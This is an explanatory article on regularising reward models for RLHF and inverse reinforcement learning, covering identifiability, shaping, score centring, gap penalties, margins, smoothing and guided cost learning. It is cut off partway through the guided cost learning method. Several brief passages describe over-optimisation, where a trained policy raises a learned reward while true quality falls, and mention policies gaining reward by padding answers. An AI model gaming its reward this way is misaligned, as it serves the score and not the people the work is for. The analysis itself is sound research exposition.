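# Regularising learned reward models: fitting preferences while keeping rewards smooth and consistent

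## Why the data alone do not determine the reward

A reward model is a function, learned from human examples or judgements, that gives a numerical score to behaviour. Reward models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Writing the reward by hand works well for a board game but is much harder for a household robot or a chatbot, so engineers fit a reward model to data and then train a second system, the policy, to raise the model's score. The policy chooses the robot's actions or writes the chatbot's text.

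Many different reward models usually fit the same data equally well. Engineers therefore add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises some reward functions more than others, for instance those with very large scores or with scores that jump from one moment to the next. The regulariser's effect on the learned reward depends on how much the data already constrain it.

### Two kinds of data, two losses

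A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task: $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$ and so on up to a final state $s_T$. The reward model gives each step a reward $r$, and the total over the trajectory is the return,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With language models, most practitioners treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so the return is just one score.

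The data come in two forms: demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert, and preferences, which are pairs of trajectories or responses with a label for the better one. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the drawbacks of demonstrations: somebody has to be able to perform the task well, the trained system struggles to outperform that person, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

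For preference data the standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B to be $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With $N$ labelled pairs, and $\tau_i^{+}$ and $\tau_i^{-}$ for the preferred and rejected member of pair $i$, the loss is

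$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(R(\tau_i^{+}) - R(\tau_i^{-})\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds about 3.05. To build such a model for text, engineers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the rest of the network stays fixed, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

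Demonstrations need a different loss, because nobody has marked an alternative as worse. Inferring a reward from observed behaviour goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning, and the usual likelihood for it goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2008. The assumption is that the expert produces good trajectories more often than bad ones, with probability

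$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau')),$$

so that a trajectory whose return is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times rarer. The sum in $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to one. (Where the environment itself is random, a factor for the chance of each transition comes in as well.) For $N$ demonstrations the loss is

$$L_{\text{demo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) + \log Z.$$

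The first term of the loss falls as the demonstrations' scores rise, and the second rises with the score of everything else. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, gradient descent adjusts each weight by comparing how often the feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often it occurs under the current model. For example, if the expert brakes three times per trip and the model predicts five, gradient descent lowers the weight on braking.

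### What a perfect fit leaves open

For most data sources, even unlimited data leave a large family of possible rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown in that case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

The data do not determine the reward's additive constant. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory changes neither loss, because the 5 cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference and against $Z$ in the demonstration loss. For language models, labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. In robotics, the model scores single steps, so the effect of a constant on the return depends on the number of steps. A bonus of 0.1 per step adds 5 to an undiscounted return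 over 50 steps and 8 over 80 steps, enough to turn an even comparison into a 95% preference for the longer attempt. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse reinforcement learning in travel research, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only where episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

Noisy preference labels carry information about the size of reward gaps as well as the order of the options. If 73% of people prefer A to B, for example, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of about 1. Comparisons without noise reveal only the order. But the size of the gap depends on the noise level the modeller assumed, since doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the predictions unchanged. And if each pair has a single label and the model ranks every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow.

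A less obvious freedom is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because what each step adds for its arrival state the next step takes away again. What survives depends on the endpoints alone:

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

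If $\Phi$ is zero in final states, the total reward of every complete trajectory from the same start $s_0$ shifts by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number may alter the best policy.

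A task with three states shows how different two such rewards can look. A robot starts at "far", moves to "near", then reaches "done", where the episode ends. It can also stay put in either of the first two states. The plain reward is −1 for every step. The shaped reward uses $\Phi = 10$ at "near" and 0 elsewhere, without discounting.

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| far → near | −1 | +9 |
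| near → done | −1 | −11 |
| staying at far | −1 | −1 |
| staying at near | −1 | −1 |
| direct route, total | −2 | −2 |

Under both rewards, the best policy goes straight to the end. Each complete trajectory from "far" also has the same return under both rewards, however long the robot takes, so on complete trajectories each loss has the same value for both rewards. But along the direct route the plain reward is constant, while the shaped one drops by 20 between neighbouring steps.

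How much room does shaping leave in general? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this for an expert who acts with some randomness, choosing better actions more often. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ for the degree of randomness. Then for any function $v$ of the state whatsoever, the reward

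$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, and $v(s)$ is the value the expert expects from state $s$ onwards. A count makes the result plausible. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The expert's policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one, and 10 remain free, one for each state. Economists had this earlier: *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar on discrete choice in 2002. An expert who always takes the single best action reveals less still, since observers never learn by how much the other actions fall short.

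### Fragments are different

Because complete trajectories can be long, labellers often compare short clips instead. Shaping adds $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return of an $n$-step clip, and two clips seldom share both endpoints, so the added terms usually do not cancel. In the example, the single steps "far → near" and "near → done" tie under the plain reward but differ by 20 under the shaped reward, which gives a near-certain preference under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing this one pair of clips can therefore distinguish two rewards that no comparison of complete trajectories from "far" could.

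Skalse and colleagues proved in general that comparisons between complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and leave it undetermined on transitions that no trajectory can reach. They also proved that comparisons between fragments of every kind determine the reward everywhere except on impossible transitions. This second result requires the exact preference probability for every possible pair of fragments, including a single step against no step. If all clips have the same length, as is convenient for labellers, a constant can again be added to the reward at every step without changing the preferences.

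The preference model also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards inside it, which is doubtful. The plain reward gives −1 both to a clip in which the robot stays at "near" and to one in which it moves to "done", but nearly everyone would prefer the second, because they look at where the robot ends up. An alternative is to model labellers as judging by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that regret models have better identifiability properties. Adding a penalty can change the reward in a way that is harmless for the policy but still conflicts with the labels, if the labels concern clips.

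### Behaviour that no label covers

The remaining gap, behaviour that the data do not cover, is the one most likely to cause damage. For demonstrations, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rewards are identifiable only up to shaping and up to changes on events that the expert's behaviour never produces. This limit applies even with perfect knowledge of the expert. A real dataset holds a few dozen demonstrations or some thousands of comparisons, so it leaves far more behaviour without evidence. If every demonstration shows a robot setting cups down, the learned reward for throwing one may be almost anything.

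The demonstration loss offers some protection here, because $\log Z$ increases with the score of every possible trajectory. But on a real robot nobody can compute $Z$ exactly. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimated it from sampled trajectories, and behaviour outside the sample does not affect the estimate. With small batches, they had to add the demonstrations to the sample because the objective frequently became unbounded without them. The preference loss has no $\log Z$ term.

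Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Shaping does not change which policy is best, so it does no harm if the policy is used in the environment that supplied the data. Arbitrary scores for unseen behaviour do matter, because policy training favours high-scoring behaviour even where the data don't support the score. Training can then raise the learned reward while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

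Changing the environment also makes previously harmless ambiguity matter. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, one can learn only the average reward of the two outcomes from demonstrations, so rewards of 0 and 10 fit as well as 5 and 5. In a new environment where the first outcome occurs nine times in ten, the action is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues showed that when rewards depend on the next state, this ambiguity can make the learned reward essentially arbitrary wherever the dynamics have changed.

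Better data can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine it up to a constant. Few projects can collect such data, so most add assumptions instead, which they can express as penalties.

### Adding a penalty

The general objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{data}}(r_\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(r_\theta),$$

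where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L_{\text{data}}$ for either of the two losses, $\Omega$ for the penalty and $\lambda \ge 0$ for its weight. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back the plain fit.

Reward learning has used penalties almost from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began with a policy known to be optimal and asked which rewards could explain it. A reward of zero everywhere always explains it, because all policies are then equally good. They therefore looked for the reward that most clearly separates the expert's action from the next best one in each state. They capped the size of the rewards and subtracted $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values from the objective. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler answer, with rewards in only a few states. If $\lambda$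 is too large, the result is again zero everywhere, which they wanted to avoid.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes this preference for wide margins as a bias in the learned reward and presents maximum-entropy methods as a way to avoid it. This is only partly right, because the entropy principle removes arbitrary assumptions about which trajectories the expert will produce but leaves the freedom that Cao and colleagues describe. Later work therefore kept penalties, at first simple ones on the size of the parameters. Finn and colleagues argued that these were too weak when a neural network represented the reward, and designed stronger ones for robot trajectories.

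A penalty can also be interpreted as a prior, which describes how plausible each reward was before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the data is proportional to the likelihood of the data times the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of a data loss and a penalty, so minimising the sum finds the most probable reward under a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\Omega)$. A penalty on squared scores corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. If $L_{\text{data}}$ is an average over $N$ examples, as above, the matching prior is $\exp(-N\lambda\Omega)$, so a fixed $\lambda$ implies a stronger prior as the dataset grows. Ramachandran and Amir developed the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, and kept the whole distribution over rewards rather than only the most probable one.

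In most statistical problems, a reasonable prior matters less as data accumulate, but in reward learning this holds only for what the data can determine. When several rewards fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, however many labels are collected. A prior that favours simplicity is not always enough to find the right reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that if we do not know how rational a person is, such a prior cannot separate the person's true reward from badly wrong ones that explain the same behaviour.

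### Selecting and biasing

A penalty can select among rewards that fit the data equally well, or it can bias the result towards a reward that fits the data less well.

Suppose 90 of 100 labellers prefer response A to response B. The best fit has a gap of 2.20 between the two scores, so scores of 2.20 and 0 fit as well as 102.20 and 100. A penalty on the square of the average score, with any positive weight $\lambda$, selects 1.10 and −1.10 from these equally good fits. The gap is still 2.20, and the model still predicts that 90% of people prefer A. A penalty on the square of the gap makes the fit worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap shrinks to about 0.92, and the model predicts that 72% of people prefer A.

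This kind of bias is sometimes useful. If the 90% came from nine labellers out of ten, the true share might well be lower, and shrinking the reward gap would be a sensible hedge. With 9,000 out of 10,000, the same shrinkage would be an error.

The same penalty can select among rewards that fit the data equally well in one task and worsen the fit in another. In the three-state task, a penalty on the squared change in reward between neighbouring steps is 0 for the plain reward and 400 for the shaped one along the direct route, so it selects the plain reward without worsening the fit on complete trajectories. In a task where the robot drops a glass, the same penalty will shrink the drop in reward or spread it over the moments before and after the fall. A rough check is to train with and without the penalty and compare the data loss on the training set. If the loss barely changes, the penalty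 is mostly selecting among equally good fits; if it rises, the penalty is trading some fit for a smoother reward. Even selection is not automatically safe, because two rewards with equal loss may disagree about behaviour outside the data, and the penalty then in effect determines what the policy will do there.

### What "well-behaved" can mean

Practitioners use the word for several properties, and a term that improves one of them may do nothing for another.

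- **Limited scale.** Scores, or the gaps between them, stay within a modest range.
- **Low sensitivity to small input changes.** Two nearly identical sensor readings, or a response and a close paraphrase of it, get similar scores.
- **Coherence along a trajectory.** The reward changes gradually from one moment to the next, or the score of a half-finished response agrees with that of the finished one. A model can satisfy this on every demonstration and still react violently to a small change in the input.
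- **Consistent orderings.** Labels can go round in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A single score per item cannot, so training has to settle the contradiction somehow. Designers may also impose an order of their own, for example that later moments of a successful attempt rank above earlier ones.
- **Sound ranking of unseen cases.** The model orders new trajectories or responses as people would. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model ranks correctly. No formula on the training data can guarantee this property, and designers add terms for the other four largely in the hope of getting it.

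## Fixing the level and scale of the scores

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss doesn't fix their overall level. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, the loss also sets no limit on the gaps between scores. Penalties and modified losses exist for both problems, but several with similar formulas constrain different quantities.

### Why the gaps keep growing

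If the preferred response outscores the other by a gap $d$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. The loss is 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and 0.000006 at a gap of 12. Its slope, $-\sigma(-d)$, is negative at every $d$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best. If the model ranks a whole dataset perfectly, doubling all the scores likewise lowers the loss on every pair. A single wrongly ranked pair would limit the scale of the scores, since its loss rises roughly in proportion to that scale, but a large network can often fit every label it trains on.

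The gap grows slowly. Once it is large, the slope of the loss is close to $-e^{-d}$, so if gradient descent acted on the gap directly, each further unit would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The final scale therefore depends on the learning rate and on when the engineers stop training, neither of which reflects what people prefer.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* that the loss widens the gap between two nearly equivalent responses in the same way as the gap between a good response and a bad one. The trained model can therefore give clearly different scores to responses that hardly differ.

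How much this matters depends on how engineers use the scores. If they sample several responses and keep the highest-scoring one, only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. Its usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of that penalty.

### A penalty on the gap

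The simplest remedy is to add $\lambda d^2$ to the loss. For one pair the objective becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \lambda d^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(-d) = 2\lambda d$. The left side shrinks as the gap widens and the right side grows, so they meet at exactly one point.

| Penalty weight λ | Best gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | approaches 100% |
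| 0.001 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 76% |

The preferred response scores higher at every penalty weight λ, and only the model's confidence changes. Increasing λ a hundredfold cuts the gap between the two scores only to about a quarter, so a first search can try values of λ a factor of ten apart. In a real reward model the pairs share parameters, so a strong penalty may also change which pairs the model ranks correctly.

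### Level and gap are separate

Any two scores can be written as $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$, where $m$ is their midpoint and $d$ is their difference. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on $m$, the level of the scores. If $r^{+}$ is the preferred response's score and $r^{-}$ is the rejected one's, three common penalties take the following forms.

| Penalty | In terms of $m$ and $d$ | Effect on the level | Effect on the gap |
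|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sum of a pair, $(r^{+}+r^{-})^2$ | $4m^2$ | pulls each pair's midpoint to zero | none |
| Squared size of each score, $(r^{+})^2+(r^{-})^2$ | $2m^2 + d^2/2$ | pulls each pair's midpoint to zero | shrinks it |
| Squared mean of a batch | (batch average of $m$)² | pulls the average midpoint to zero | none |

The squared pair sum comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), which studies ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores engineers combine. The level matters when combining scores. If one model's scores are all 10 points below the others', taking the lowest score across the group always selects that model. The penalty removes such offsets without worsening the fit, at least when each response appears in only one pair.

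Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, an official documentation page for its TRL training library, gives the same formula and recommends a coefficient of 0.01, though the library leaves the term off by default. The page also describes the older practice of calculating the model's average score after training and subtracting it. Subtraction shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount, whereas the penalty acts on each pair. Under the penalty, a score of zero means roughly "as good as a typical training response to this prompt". A pair of excellent responses to one prompt and a pair of terrible responses to another will therefore both have scores centred on zero, so one still cannot tell from the scores which prompt the policy handles better.

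The statement that the pair sum leaves the gap alone fails when labellers have ranked several responses to the same prompt. Take three responses with scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that all three pairs are in the data. Then

$$(a+b)^2 + (a+c)^2 + (b+c)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + (a+b+c)^2,$$

which is zero only if all three scores are zero. On ranked lists the centring term therefore also works as a penalty on size, and engineers who add it only to fix the level will get some shrinkage as well.

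For a single pair, penalising the squared scores with weight λ shrinks the gap $d$ exactly as much as penalising $d^2$ with weight λ/2. Engineers who want to limit both the level and the scale can use the squared-score penalty alone.

Centring can do harm in robotics, where the model scores single steps and attempts differ in length. In the three-state task from the previous section, the plain reward is −1 for every step, which gives the robot a reason to finish quickly. If the training data consist of clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how well the model fits them. A centring penalty then favours adding 1, because that makes the average reward zero. Every step now earns zero, so the robot has no reason to finish. In tasks that can end early, the designer has to set the level deliberately or include comparisons between attempts of different lengths.

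### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, centre the scores of a whole training batch instead of each pair. For a batch of $B$ pairs the penalty is

$$\Omega = \left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_i^{+} + r_i^{-}\big)\right)^2.$$

The network's last layer computes the score by multiplying the hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, by a weight vector $W$. The score is thus the length of $W$ times the length of $h$ times the cosine of the angle between them. Hong and colleagues found that the length of $W$ stayed close to its starting value of 1 during training, but the difference between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing and became more spread out, with a long tail of large values. They concluded that uneven hidden-state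 lengths are the main cause of poor generalisation in reward models, and proposed the penalty to control those lengths.

Pushing the batch sum towards zero does not by itself limit extreme scores. A batch with scores of 50, −50, 1 and −1 has a penalty of zero, while a batch with four scores of 1 has a penalty of 1. The slope of Ω with respect to any single score is proportional to the batch mean, so it is the same for every score in the batch, and an extreme score is corrected no more than a moderate one. Hong and colleagues base their argument about outliers on a different gradient, one proportional to the individual score. That is the gradient of a penalty on the mean squared score.

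Averaged over many random batches, Ω equals the square of the overall mean plus the variance of the pair midpoints divided by $B$. With batches of 128 pairs, the size used in the experiments, the penalty weakly discourages pairs in which both scores are very high or both very low. The gap between the two scores in a pair still does not affect the penalty, because both responses are always in the same batch.

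Even so, the hidden-state lengths varied much less in the models trained with the penalty. This may be because all scores depend on the same parameters, so if a few long hidden states push the batch mean up, lowering the mean may shorten them. The experiments did not include a comparison with a plain penalty on squared sizes, which would help to settle this.

To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues trained on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels in place of people. They then measured agreement with ArmoRM on four test splits:

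- **In-domain:** the training prompts, with other responses from the same 17 models.
- **Unseen prompts:** new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models.
- **Unseen response models:** the training prompts, with responses from four other language models.
- **Both unseen:** new prompts, with responses from the four other models.

The in-domain split has one pair per prompt, so the measure is accuracy. The other splits have four responses per prompt, and the measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The results for reward models built on Llama-3.2 3B are typical.

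| Loss | In-domain (accuracy) | Unseen prompts (τ) | Unseen response models (τ) | Both unseen (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.848 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Hinge loss, no gain beyond a set gap | 0.846 | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Gap divided by the size of the scores | 0.816 | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Extra terms that widen the gap | 0.838 | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| Batch-wise sum-to-zero | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |

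The penalty gave the best result on all three harder splits, as it did for the other three base models in the full table. Widening the gaps made the results worse, which fits the diagnosis. Removing the size of the scores from the loss made the results worse still, so the size evidently carries useful information.

The gains are modest. Without ties, a rise of 0.02 in τ means the model orders about one more pair in a hundred correctly, and for Qwen2.5 1.5B the improvement on the hardest split was under 0.001. The choice of training data had a much larger effect. Under the plain loss, τ on new prompts was 0.07 to 0.13 lower across the four base models when the responses came from unfamiliar models rather than familiar ones.

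Hong and colleagues next trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1 8B and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes many pairs with subtle differences. As λ increased from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. They consider this a worthwhile trade-off because RM-Bench's developers found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the resulting policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. The comparison is not fully controlled, since the model for λ = 0 was another team's published checkpoint.

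The last test was to train a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy against each 8B reward model and compare the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against reference answers and the win rate is corrected for length. The win rate was 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The 7% gain reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The effect on length was far larger, with responses 39% shorter on average under the penalised model. Because this policy scored at least as well with much shorter answers, it probably found fewer ways to gain reward by padding.

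Centring the scores cannot itself explain the difference between the policies. The training algorithm, RLOO, sampled two responses per prompt and compared their scores, so any constant added to both cancels out. The penalty must have changed the order of the responses or the gaps between their scores, which its formula does only indirectly.

### Margins and softened labels

Other methods change the target gap itself. When Meta trained Llama 2, its labellers also recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the team subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap inside the loss:

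$$-\log\sigma(d - m).$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the settings Meta tried: a margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A pair with a margin of 3 needs a score gap of 6 to reach the same loss as a pair with no margin and a gap of 3. TRL supports margins through an extra data column, which can hold, for example, the difference between the two responses' ratings.

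A margin does not limit the scale of the scores, although engineers often group margins with regularisers. With a margin, the loss still falls as the gap grows, and it falls more steeply than without one. With the penalty $\lambda d^2$ and λ = 0.01, a margin of 3 raises the best gap from 2.8 to about 5.2. Margins therefore work best alongside a size penalty, which keeps the overall scale finite while the margins set the relative widths of the gaps.

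Label smoothing does limit the gap, without any penalty term. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$. With 10% smoothing the best gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, the same as if 90 of 100 labellers had agreed. But every pair gets the same target, however clear or doubtful the judgement. The targets can also conflict. If the data rank A over B, B over C and A over C, the three gaps cannot all be 2.2, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The total loss is then lowest with gaps of about 1.6, 1.6 and 3.3.

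Where labellers have recorded how strong each preference is, engineers can vary the smoothing accordingly. One scheme assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of strength, which gives target gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to strength. For a single pair with a gap penalty, multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as dividing λ by 3.

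In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed a regulariser that preserves the network's ability to generate text, and compared it with margins and 10% label smoothing as baselines. They trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows average scores.

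| Base model and data | Bradley–Terry | With margin | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |

With Gemma, margins do better than smoothing on the small dataset and slightly worse on the large one. With Mistral, smoothing beats the plain loss on the small dataset and ties with it on the large one, while margins do worse than the plain loss on both. These results don't support a general rule about dataset size.

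Much of the variation comes from the reasoning category. For Mistral with 40,000 comparisons, the reasoning score was 57.9 with the plain loss, 43.6 with margins and 79.7 with smoothing. Smoothing also lowered the safety score from 74.7 to 67.5. On held-out comparisons from the training source, Gemma models trained with either method scored within a point of those trained with the plain loss, so most of what the two methods changed would not be visible from that score alone.

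### Caps and learned thresholds

Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the gap that depends on the pair. With a cap $c$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(c - d) - \log\sigma(d).$$

One term favours a gap below $c$ and the other favours a gap above zero, so by symmetry the best gap is $c/2$. The cap $c$ is lower for similar responses. Similarity is either the ratio of the responses' lengths or the angle between their representations in BERT, a small language model. In the main settings of the BERT version, two identical texts get a cap of about 5, so their best gap is 2.5. At a similarity of 0.9, the best gap is 3.6.

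This builds in the assumption that similar texts are similar in quality. This is often reasonable, but two solutions to a maths problem can differ by one digit even though only one is right.

With the BERT version, held-out accuracy rose from 54.9% to 56.5% on dialogue and from 72.2% to 72.6% on summarisation. On each task, policies trained against the capped models won about 2 percentage points more of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged. The cap is unlikely to explain the dialogue result, because the gaps that Zhou and colleagues plot for that task are all below 0.4, where a cap of 5 or more changes the slope of the loss by less than 3%.

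In the control run with random caps on the summarisation task, the reward model's accuracy fell by only half a point, to 71.7%, but the policy's win rate fell from 70.5% to 50.5%. A fixed cap for all pairs did almost as badly. An unstable training run could have the same result, but these figures suggest that the size of the scores can greatly affect a policy even when held-out accuracy barely changes.

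Afsharrad and colleagues object to margins, scaled losses and softened labels alike, because somebody has to pick the numbers by hand and none of these methods comes with a model of how people choose between "better" and "slightly better". They propose to learn the boundaries between the grades from the data. A set of increasing thresholds divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. If the grade "better" lies between thresholds $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_b$, its probability at gap $d$ is

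$$\sigma(\zeta_b - d) - \sigma(\zeta_a - d).$$

For instance, with thresholds of 1.5 and 3, a gap of 2 gives "better" a probability of 35%. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

Here too, the scores can grow without limit, now along with the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if every training pair already falls in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This keeps the thresholds finite, so the best score gap is also finite for every grade with a threshold on both sides. The strongest grade has no upper threshold, so under the probability formula a wider gap still lowers the loss for pairs with that grade. Limiting those gaps would require a penalty on the scores themselves.

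They compared the method with margins, scaled losses and softened labels, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations. Shifting every label by one grade, as labellers who grade too strictly or too generously might, hardly changed its RewardBench average, since the thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift.

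On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average gap of 3.8 and in some cases by as much as 20. The threshold model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.5 and never by more than 2.5. Making fewer errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because a penalty that shrinks the whole scale also shrinks the gaps. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs would show whether the errors shrank more than the scale did.

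## Smoothness and steady-progress terms in learning from demonstrations

A robot's reward model scores every moment of an attempt. Even when their level and scale are sensible, those scores can jump from one moment to the next. Fitting the model to complete trajectories doesn't prevent this, because the loss uses only each trajectory's total score. Finn, Levine and Abbeel addressed the problem in guided cost learning, their 2016 method for learning from demonstrations, by adding two penalties. One penalises uneven change over time, and the other is meant to encourage steady progress towards the goal, although the second penalty as printed doesn't match its description.

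Finn and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed ($c = -r$). The robot tries to minimise the total cost of a trajectory, $c(\tau)$.

### Estimating the sum over all trajectories

Written with costs, the $Z$ in the demonstration loss is the sum of $\exp(-c(\tau))$ over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning estimates it from $M$ sampled trajectories:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-c(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

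The first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the samples, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampler produces trajectory $\tau$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for uneven sampling, so if one trajectory turns up ten times as often as another, each copy counts a tenth as much. Some earlier methods left this correction out. When Finn and colleagues left it out on a simulated point mass with a known true cost, they recovered roughly the right average trajectory, but with far too much variation around it.

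The estimate is poor if the samples miss the cheap trajectories, which contribute most to the sum. An ideal sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to $\exp(-c)$, because every term would then be equal. The method therefore trains a policy to lower the current cost while keeping its behaviour varied, and uses that policy as the sampler. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy and adds the new trajectories to the sample.
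2. Gradient steps lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the samples, the cheap ones most of all.
3. The policy trains on the updated cost, within a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy.

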